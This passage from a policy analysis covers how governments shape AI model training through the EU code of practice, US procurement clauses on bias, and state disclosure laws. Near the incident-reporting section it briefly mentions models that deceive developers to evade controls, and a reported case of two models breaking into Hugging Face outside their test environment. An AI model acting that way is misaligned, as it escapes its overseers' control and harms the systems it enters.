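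The code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to include a changelog describing how and why they updated a framework, and to give the AI Office the unredacted updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Officials can therefore compare the versions themselves. The public may see only a summary, so Zhu's proposal to make companies list each change would help outsiders more than the AI Office.

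Much then depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's thresholds. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In November 2026, three civil society groups still complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

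### Does it make voluntary practice compulsory?

The code is closely linked to what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with relevant excerpts from leading companies' public documents. A technique that a few companies adopt voluntarily can become best practice, then something the AI Office expects, and finally an item in a non-signatory's gap analysis, without the Parliament or the Council ever voting on it.

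Legally, however, the Commission can penalise a non-signatory only for breaching the Act, and the company can comply by means other than the code. A company that does so has to explain how its approach meets the Act, but the legislature accepted that burden when it wrote broad duties and provided for a code to spell them out. The objection is stronger against later guidance, because the AI Office can issue it without the published drafts and rounds of comment that preceded the code.

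The burden may also affect models sold outside Europe. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe two opposing views. The first is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and confine the extra documentation to its European customers. The second is that the code becomes a global baseline for signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and varying the model by market costs too much. Each view probably fits a different part of the code. A company can limit its documentation form to the EU, but filtering its training data changes the model for all its customers.

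### Replacement by a harmonised standard

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act allow providers to rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that followed the standard would then be presumed to conform with the duties the standard covered. If the Commission requested such a standard in December 2026 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be available around May 2030.

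The first standard might well cover only some of the duties, such as model evaluation. The Act does not specify what would then happen to the rest of the code, but the most sensible reading is that providers could keep relying on it.

Companies would gain legal certainty from the change, but new training techniques would probably take longer to become binding. A standards committee could leave out experimental methods, and adding one later would require another round of drafting and consensus. The committee could reduce this problem by standardising how to test whether a model has hazardous knowledge and letting developers choose how to remove it.

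## Government purchasing

A government can also impose a training requirement as a customer. The US government once promoted air bags by buying cars that had them, and the Defense Department makes cybersecurity certification a condition of some contracts. For AI, the most developed example concerns political bias. In July 2025 a presidential order told agencies to buy only language models free of built-in ideological judgments. The order led to a contract clause on how companies train their models, without a vote in Congress. This happened within 15 months, less than half the time EN 18286 took.

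### From an executive order to a contract clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order binds only federal agencies and affects AI companies through what those agencies may buy. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

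A developer could breach the neutrality principle by choosing one-sided training data, rewarding partisan answers during fine-tuning, or adding hidden instructions after training. The ban on encoding judgments covers only deliberate acts, so a developer whose model picked up a political slant from ordinary web text would not breach it, although the model might still fail to be a nonpartisan tool.

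OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), turned the order into purchasing policy on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to address both principles in every new solicitation for a large language model. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lets each agency choose its own contract wording.

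#### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers (the officials who sign and manage contracts), took effect on 8 May 2026. It contains a clause requiring contractors to "design, configure, operate, and maintain" AI systems according to both principles.

That list leaves out training, but other parts of the clause cover it. The contractor warrants that its development process promotes factual answers, for example through curated data. If the department reports repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must correct them at its own expense, possibly through "additional training or tuning". It must also give advance notice of material changes to training data sources, as far as it knows of them and can disclose them.

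The Energy clause also changes what neutrality means. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. This is closer to a performance rule, which the department can test without investigating anyone's motives. It is also harder to satisfy, because an accurate model has to disfavour some viewpoints. For example, a model that correctly answers that the Moon landings happened disfavours the view that NASA faked them. The clause does not rank accuracy and neutrality, so it does not settle conflicts between them.

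#### GSA's three versions

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, affects more purchases because many agencies buy through GSA's contracts. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma and left out the executive order's exception for judgments prompted by the user.

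The June draft, published as GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), dropped that example but was stricter in other ways. As Jenner & Block pointed out, contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, so they could no longer excuse a failure by citing a supplier's commercial practices. The draft also listed ways a contractor might embed ideological judgments, including fine-tuning and the selection of training data.

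Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause removes the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles. The clause instead requires reasonable efforts to train the model to give factual answers.

| Document | What it requires about training | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Developers must not intentionally encode ideological judgments | Absolute, but covers only deliberate acts |
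| M-26-04, December 2025 | Agencies must put both principles into contracts and request documents that often summarise training | Each agency decides |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Systems must be factual and neutral by default; retraining is a possible remedy | Mostly absolute, with some duties limited to reasonable measures |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The contractor must see that the system is "developed and monitored" under both principles | "Commercial efforts" |
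| GSA draft, June 2026 | The same, plus a ban on embedding ideology through "training data selection, fine-tuning" and other methods | "Ensure" |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | The contractor must "design, train, and configure" the model for factual answers | "Reasonable efforts" |

The June draft came closest to regulating a technique, because it named the training steps where a breach could occur. The final clause is the first of these texts to require a contractor to train a model towards a goal, but it sets no measure of success. A contractor can satisfy most of the clause by showing that it tried, so the clause is more like a management rule than a performance rule.

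#### Which comments changed the text

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. It did not expect to publish a line-by-line list of its changes, so the best evidence of a commenter's influence is how closely the final text matches their requests.

One of GSA's changes closely matches a request in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, objected that no current model can guarantee truthful answers, because all of them sometimes make facts up. It asked for "commercially reasonable efforts", and GSA adopted "reasonable efforts". The coalition also wanted testable criteria in place of "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas", but GSA removed the neutrality requirement instead of defining it.

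Civil-liberties groups had also objected to the principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups made them a main concern of their joint letter (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the principles' removal and called the requirement "unworkable" technically and contractually.

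The rewritten clause applies a "reasonable efforts" standard to designing, training and configuring the model, but the same sentence then states that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" when information is incomplete. Read literally, this is still an absolute duty that no current model could always meet. M-26-04 also still requires agencies to address neutrality in their contracts, so an agency that buys a model through GSA may have to add its own neutrality term, perhaps one like the Energy Department's.

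#### A class deviation

GSA put the clause into force through a class deviation, a decision to depart from its published purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. The memo that approves GSA's class deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), is part of a programme to simplify procurement. Among other requirements, the programme tells agencies to minimise purchasing regulations that have no basis in a statute or executive order. GSA added a long new clause as part of this effort to cut regulations, though Executive Order 14319 provides a basis for at least part of the clause.

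The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Contracting officers could use it earlier, and they may add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or issues a formal regulation, which would require another round of public comment.

### Foreign systems and refusals

The June draft dropped two of the March draft's most disputed terms. The first prohibited contractors from using foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Jenner & Block read this as covering open-source data and research. On that reading, an American model might have failed the test because its developer had used a dataset compiled in Europe. The June draft instead required contractors to "maximize" their use of models under US jurisdiction and control, and allowed incidental foreign components that brought no security risk or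 foreign control. The final clause still has requirements on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open models.

The second term barred a system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA released the draft soon after a dispute over a similar demand. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Defense Department had reportedly insisted that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

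The March draft specified that the bar on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A contractor would have had to switch off filters and instructions that caused refusals, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. Developers who wanted to keep their limits would therefore have had a reason to build them into the weights. In June, GSA dropped both the bar and a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

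### What the buyer can demand and do

#### Documents

M-26-04 requires agencies to request at least four things from anyone offering a language model: an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report biased outputs, and a model, system or data card. Such a card often summarises the model's training, risks, safeguards and test scores. The memorandum does not specify how detailed this summary must be, so a developer can probably submit the card it already publishes.

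An agency that needs more information, such as when the public will use the model, can ask what the developer did during pre-training and post-training to make answers factual. It can also ask for bias test results and ask which training took place outside the United States. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the buyer from trying to fine-tune the model, which is the strongest check on whether it lacks hazardous knowledge.

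M-26-04 also lets agencies ask about changes that a developer made to comply with another government's rules. The June draft went further and required 30 days' notice before any "training change" made for a non-US law or policy. A developer that began filtering its data to satisfy the EU code of practice might well have had to warn its US government customers first. The notice would have given those customers time to object, though it would not have prohibited the filter.

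#### Notices

Under the final clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, worsens performance or weakens safety guardrails. If a developer stopped filtering weapons material out of its training data and the next version of its model was more willing to help with weapons, the contractor would have to report the change. It is less clear whether the contractor would have to report the missing filter if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

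A separate rule gives the contractor 72 hours to report its own breaches. The June draft applied this to "any known non-adherence", and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that officials would receive many reports of trivial paperwork lapses. GSA narrowed the duty to material violations, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

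#### The government's own tests

The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. M-26-04 mentions prompt pairs as one method. A tester could ask a model for the best arguments for one party's tax plan, then for the other party's, and compare the answers. A consistent difference would show a slant, but not whether it came from the training data, fine-tuning or hidden instructions. An agency can therefore learn from the test that a model is unsuitable without learning whether the contractor made reasonable efforts in training.

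Under the June draft, GSA could keep its benchmarks secret unless it used biased outputs as grounds for action against a contractor. Secrecy keeps developers from training a model on the test questions, as Chinese companies can do because they write their own questions. But it also makes it hard for a contractor to know what standard it has to meet.

#### Suspension and termination

The June draft allowed the government to suspend use of a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final clause allows suspension "at any time". GSA broadened the government's remedy while weakening the contractor's duty. An agency that dislikes a model's answers can stop using it without proving that anything went wrong in training.

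If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs (the cost of taking the system out of service). The March draft set no limit on these costs. Under the June draft, contracting officers would fill in a percentage, and the coalition said this made it impossible for bidders to judge the risk. The final clause caps the costs at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor could owe up to $500,000 on a $2 million order. Losing later sales would probably matter more to a large developer than these costs.

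M-26-04 also tells agencies to label the bias requirements as material to payment, which makes it easier to terminate a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The Energy Department can also withhold payment and record the breach in the performance evaluations that agencies consult when awarding later contracts.

### Flowdown and open models

The company that sells a model to the government often did not train it. It may be a reseller, a consultancy or a software firm that builds on another company's model. Flowdown is meant to bind the company that did train the model, by making the main contractor impose some of its own contract terms on its suppliers.

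The Energy clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier. GSA's March draft made the contractor answerable for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June draft divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and gave each group its own terms.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from companies at both ends of the supply chain. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia argued that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never receive government data and may have no relationship with the government. Since those publishers could not comply, the rule would exclude their models. The Professional Services Council (2026), a contractors'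 association, also called the flowdown terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

The coalition added that large developers do not renegotiate their standard terms for each customer. It proposed that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of approved suppliers. This seems the most practical idea in the comments for a training requirement, because the government has far more bargaining power than a small reseller.

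GSA adopted Nvidia's principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Contract requirements now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for compliance and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. According to Wiley, the contractor demonstrates compliance through subcontract terms that pass on the requirements, subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks.

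Flowdown terms that cover only companies handling government data work well for rules on data security but badly for rules on training. If a contractor sends an agency's prompts to a developer's servers, the terms apply to the developer. If the contractor instead downloads the developer's weights and runs them on its own machines, they do not apply, because the developer handles no government data. The contractor must still make reasonable efforts to "train" the model, but pre-training is over and it can only fine-tune or configure what it downloaded. For models that contractors host themselves, the training duty no longer applies to the company that did most of the training.

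#### Three kinds of openness

The final clause defines a fully open model as one whose design, weights, code and datasets are all available for public inspection. An open-weight model is one whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. An open component is open-source software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute.

Contractors must pass the foreign origin and control terms to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open models or open components. The distinction makes sense because outsiders can look for a hidden political slant or security flaw more easily when they can inspect the training data. It also gives developers a small incentive to publish their data, though few developers of the most capable models are likely to do so for that alone.

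M-26-04 does not require agencies to apply the bias principles to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although they should still check those models before use.

### How far a purchasing requirement reaches

GSA's clause binds only companies that sell to the government or supply those that do, and it does not cover tools that contractors use internally unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The Energy Department excludes its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run facilities such as the national laboratories, because applying the policy to research was too complicated. Some companies told GSA that they might seek government business outside GSA's contracts, where they would still be subject to M-26-04 but not to the clause.

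The government still depends on information that developers choose to share. Vought acknowledges that when an agency buys through an intermediary, the developer's willingness to cooperate determines what the agency can learn or change. If a reseller has never seen the training data, its attestation is weak evidence of how the developer trained the model.

The terms are also vague. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, thought an administration with a political agenda could stretch even the new wording on accuracy and objectivity, though the final version left less room for this than the drafts. Two contracting officers could judge the same model differently because neither the order nor the clause includes a shared test.

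Purchasing rules are also easy to reverse. A president can revoke the executive order, OMB can replace its memorandum, and GSA can rescind a class deviation, all without Congress. In April 2025, for example, OMB rescinded and replaced the previous administration's memoranda on AI use and purchasing. OMB memorandum M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The requirement would still have some force after that day. The executive order has no matching expiry date, the Energy Department's letter applies until the department replaces or cancels it, and GSA's clause remains policy until GSA changes or withdraws it. Existing contracts would normally keep their terms. But OMB would no longer be instructing agencies to put the principles into new contracts. A developer planning a training run for 2028 therefore has little reason to redesign it around this requirement,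 whereas a contractor can change a system prompt in a day.

### Should purchasing steer how models behave?

When a developer changes its training for a federal agency, the change usually reaches its private customers too, although they had no say in the contract and no legislature approved the change. The coalition raised a related concern that the June draft might have required contractors to build a separate government version of each commercial model, which would conflict with the administration's policy of buying commercial products.

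Political bias makes this objection more serious, because officials could use the government's buying power to favour their own views. The US government would face strong free-speech objections if it ordered private companies to publish only neutral answers, and critics can argue that it should not get the same result through contracts. In a 2013 case about public health grants, the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on the activity it funds, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that activity.

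A government agency, like any buyer, has to decide what it wants. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits or taxes has good reason to require accurate answers and to reject a model that adds political opinions. If the agency sets no requirements, the model it gets will still reflect the developer's choices. The developer can decline the sale, or configure a version for the government without changing the model it sells to others.

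This reply justifies requirements about how a system performs in the government's own work, especially where the agency can measure the result. It is a weaker defence of terms about training because they are the most likely to affect other customers. The final GSA clause is easier to defend than the June draft because it concerns factual answers and lets the contractor choose how to achieve them. Its weakest point is that it combines undefined tests for ideological content with a right to suspend a model at any time. An official could use the two together to punish a viewpoint, and the contractor would find little in the text to support an objection.

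A purchasing rule on hazardous biology data would avoid much of the political objection, because "instructions for growing a pathogen" is easier to define than "ideology" and few customers want a model that gives such instructions. The rule would still change the product for everyone. The government could adopt it as quickly as it adopted the bias clause, and a later administration could remove it just as quickly.

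### The EU's model clauses

The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, but no European authority requires buyers to use them. A network of public buyers and experts, supported by the European Commission, published the first version in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

The full version turns many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into promises from the supplier to the buyer. One is to apply suitable data governance to the datasets used for training, validation and testing. A city buying software to assess benefit claims could therefore demand properly governed training data now, although the Act's own duty for such systems does not apply until December 2027. The city could also enforce that promise itself instead of waiting for a regulator.

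The European clauses take their content from a law that the Parliament and the Council adopted, so they raise less concern about officials inventing requirements through contracts. They also have less force, because each European buyer has to choose the clauses and persuade its supplier to accept them, whereas one GSA decision changed the terms of new AI purchases across its contracts. The difficulty with upstream developers also arises in Europe, because a supplier that builds on someone else's language model can promise good data governance only for the data it controls or can get information about.

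## Disclosure and reporting laws

A disclosure law can apply to every developer above a threshold, whereas purchasing terms apply only to companies that supply a government. Legislators can also pass a disclosure law without deciding which training techniques work. The EU and California require developers to publish information about their training data. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

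These laws require developers to disclose different information about training to the public, to regulators and to companies that build on their models. For example, a developer that removes texts on growing pathogens from its training data may have to describe the filter to a regulator but not to the public.

### What the public learns

#### The EU's training-data summary

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form, which covers all stages from pre-training to fine-tuning. Providers give the amount of text, images and other material within very broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, and describe their other sources. They must also list the top 10%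 of web domains by volume of content scraped, or for smaller companies the top 5% or the top 1,000.

Providers can give less detail on the form where the information is commercially sensitive. They can describe licensed data briefly, because the rightsholders already know about the deal. They have to name a private dataset from another supplier only if the dataset is publicly known, and they don't have to disclose their exact mix of sources. But they must name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data, which would reveal whether they had distilled a competitor's model.

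The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection. Its list of scraped domains will probably include a newspaper's site but not a small blog. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell owners of unlisted sites on request whether their sites were scraped.

The form is much less useful to someone interested in safety. Its section on data processing covers respect for copyright and the removal of illegal content. A textbook chapter on growing viruses is usually legal, so a developer that filtered it out would not have to mention the filter. The Commission chose to keep confidential exactly how providers curate their data.

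#### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, required developers to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. According to the summary of existing law in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it covers generative AI systems available to Californians that were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it also applies to small companies.

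The documentation AB 2013 requires is a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. This requirement comes closer than the EU form to covering a filter that removes pathogen data, but a developer might satisfy it with one sentence about removing harmful content. The law sets no penalty of its own.

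#### Reports on frontier models

California's SB 53 took effect on the same day, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the statute, as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer releasing such a model must publish information that includes its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

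None of the listed items concerns training. New York and Illinois copied the list, and all three states accept a system card that contains the information. The states' frontier AI laws apply to training only through a separate document, the developer's risk framework.

### What regulators learn

The AI Office can learn far more than the public can, because it can request a provider's technical documentation on training methods, data and compute. A pathogen filter would belong under data curation in the code of practice's form.

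California receives less information about training and more about risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents, starting in January 2027.

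The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. Under the state definition, a break-in that hurt nobody and did limited damage would be reportable only if the models had deceived their developer in the way the law describes.

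#### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The US federal government once required companies to report large training runs, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that were training powerful models, or planned to, had to report the training itself, how they protected it from theft, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

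In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The states later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold, but none of them requires a developer to report that it has begun a large training run, which was the most useful part of the federal duty for a government that wanted to act before a model existed.

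### What companies that build on a model learn

Under the EU AI Act, providers must also give documentation to companies that build products on their models. In the code's form, this documentation covers how the provider cleaned and processed the data, but not its training techniques or the reasons for its design choices. A company making a hiring tool could use it to look for groups the data might represent badly. The Commission expects the public summary to help with this too.

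Gao reports that the Commission has opened a channel for companies that use a provider's AI model to complain about the provider's technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity. These companies are more likely than most outsiders to notice a false or useless description because they work with the model every day. But a small company may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

The three state frontier laws do not require developers to provide a document specifically for business customers. A customer in Chicago that wants to know how a developer filtered its training data has to rely on the public documents or negotiate for more.

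### The three state frontier laws

SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then commissioned the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions in the legislature and that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

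Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so that a first violation can now cost $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois used the same template in July 2026 and added an audit requirement.

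| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework | Must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects | Must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk |
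| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Because of the revenue test, a start-up that trains a frontier model but earns $400 million a year has to publish the short report and disclose incidents, without needing a framework. The main penalty clauses in all three laws also name only large developers, so the start-up might break its few duties without facing these fines. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. By comparison, the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever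 is higher, for a deficient training-data summary.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to register their names, addresses, owners and contacts, which reveal little about training. But the Act also lets the state office that runs the scheme consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to ask every large developer whether it filters hazardous biology data, without going back to the legislature.

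California's officials have less freedom to change who is covered. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definitions that determine this, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators would have to pass another bill to change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

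### How a duty to disclose becomes a duty to act

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the statute binds the developer to the training requirements it includes there. Suppose a company promises in its framework to remove texts on growing pathogens from all its pretraining data. If it then trains its next frontier model on unfiltered data, the attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with the framework. The state would not have to prove that filtering works or that anyone was harmed.

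The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the best practices the industry agrees on. If NIST published a test for filtered data, a developer would have to use it only if it had promised to in its framework. This gives a voluntary standard more force than in Texas, where following a NIST document can only help a company defend itself.

Other clauses make it harder for a large developer to abandon its framework unnoticed. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who assesses or manages these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate.

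In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific commitment. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required the safeguards only for models that combined this risk with the ability to act on their own for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

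#### Checking that a firm does what it published

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness for promises about training, because customers cannot see the training data. Press reports may reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but they rarely reveal which documents its developer filtered out two years earlier.

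Illinois's audit deals with part of this problem. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. For the pathogen filter, this should include the filter's code and logs. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

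The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor determines whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. For example, an auditor can find that a developer ran a promised filter on only half its data, but is not required to decide whether the filter was good enough.

### Where the duty stops

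A company can comply with a disclosure law by reporting that it took no action. Under AB 2013, for example, a developer that never cleaned its training data can post a statement saying so. The state frontier laws require a little more, because a developer's framework must contain protocols for managing and reducing catastrophic risk, but they don't require any particular safeguard. A developer could write that it doesn't filter its training data and relies on blocking dangerous answers instead.

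A company that fears penalties also has reason to promise less. "We will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate" is much harder to breach than "We will remove 95% of hazardous documents". New York's requirement for detail limits this somewhat, but a company could still meet it by describing a weak practice in detail. Companies can also weaken their promises later. The three laws require a company to justify a material change but not to get approval for it, and the company can publish the justification up to 30 days after making the change. Zhu's study of company frameworks found that most revisions weakened or removed a commitment.

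The laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap because it excludes risk from information a model provides if that information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from another source. Most of the texts a pathogen filter removes come from public websites and journals, so a developer could argue that a model that only repeats them creates no risk its framework must address. The argument is weaker if the model combines scattered facts into expert help for a particular weapon, since the combined result may not be available elsewhere.

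Unlike the American states, the EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk as well as document it. A provider that told the AI Office it did nothing about biological weapons would be giving evidence of its own violation, while in the American states the same statement might show that it had reported honestly.

#### Why legislators accept this limit

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the related argument that governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence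 for better rules later.

The public evidence on data filtering comes from small models, which is a good argument for a first law that requires disclosure. If several large developers had to describe their filters and report how well they worked, a legislature could decide whether to make filtering compulsory. But SB 53 does not require comparable figures on training, so it may produce descriptions of different filters with no way to rank them.

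### How good the disclosures are

Few AI providers initially published the summary of training content that EU law requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began more than five months earlier. Some providers could cite the transition period for older models, but it did not cover new ones. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, so the count mainly measures how companies behave before the duty can be enforced.

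Blankvoort and colleagues also built a quality test, because a published form is not necessarily useful. It has 242 checks, of which 46 concern scraped data and 17 concern data processing. Some test whether the information is complete and consistent, others whether people can find and understand it. The AI Office could use such a checklist to compare providers, but it would still have to examine a provider's records to learn whether a complete answer was true.

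The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed among the least about training data and compute. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The gap between companies in 2025 is more informative because all were scored on the same indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice rather than a technical necessity.

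The index appeared in December 2025, just before AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of their effects. There is less evidence on the first SB 53 frameworks. After almost a year, according to Singer and colleagues, California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. They also conclude that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

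### Trade secrets and compelled speech

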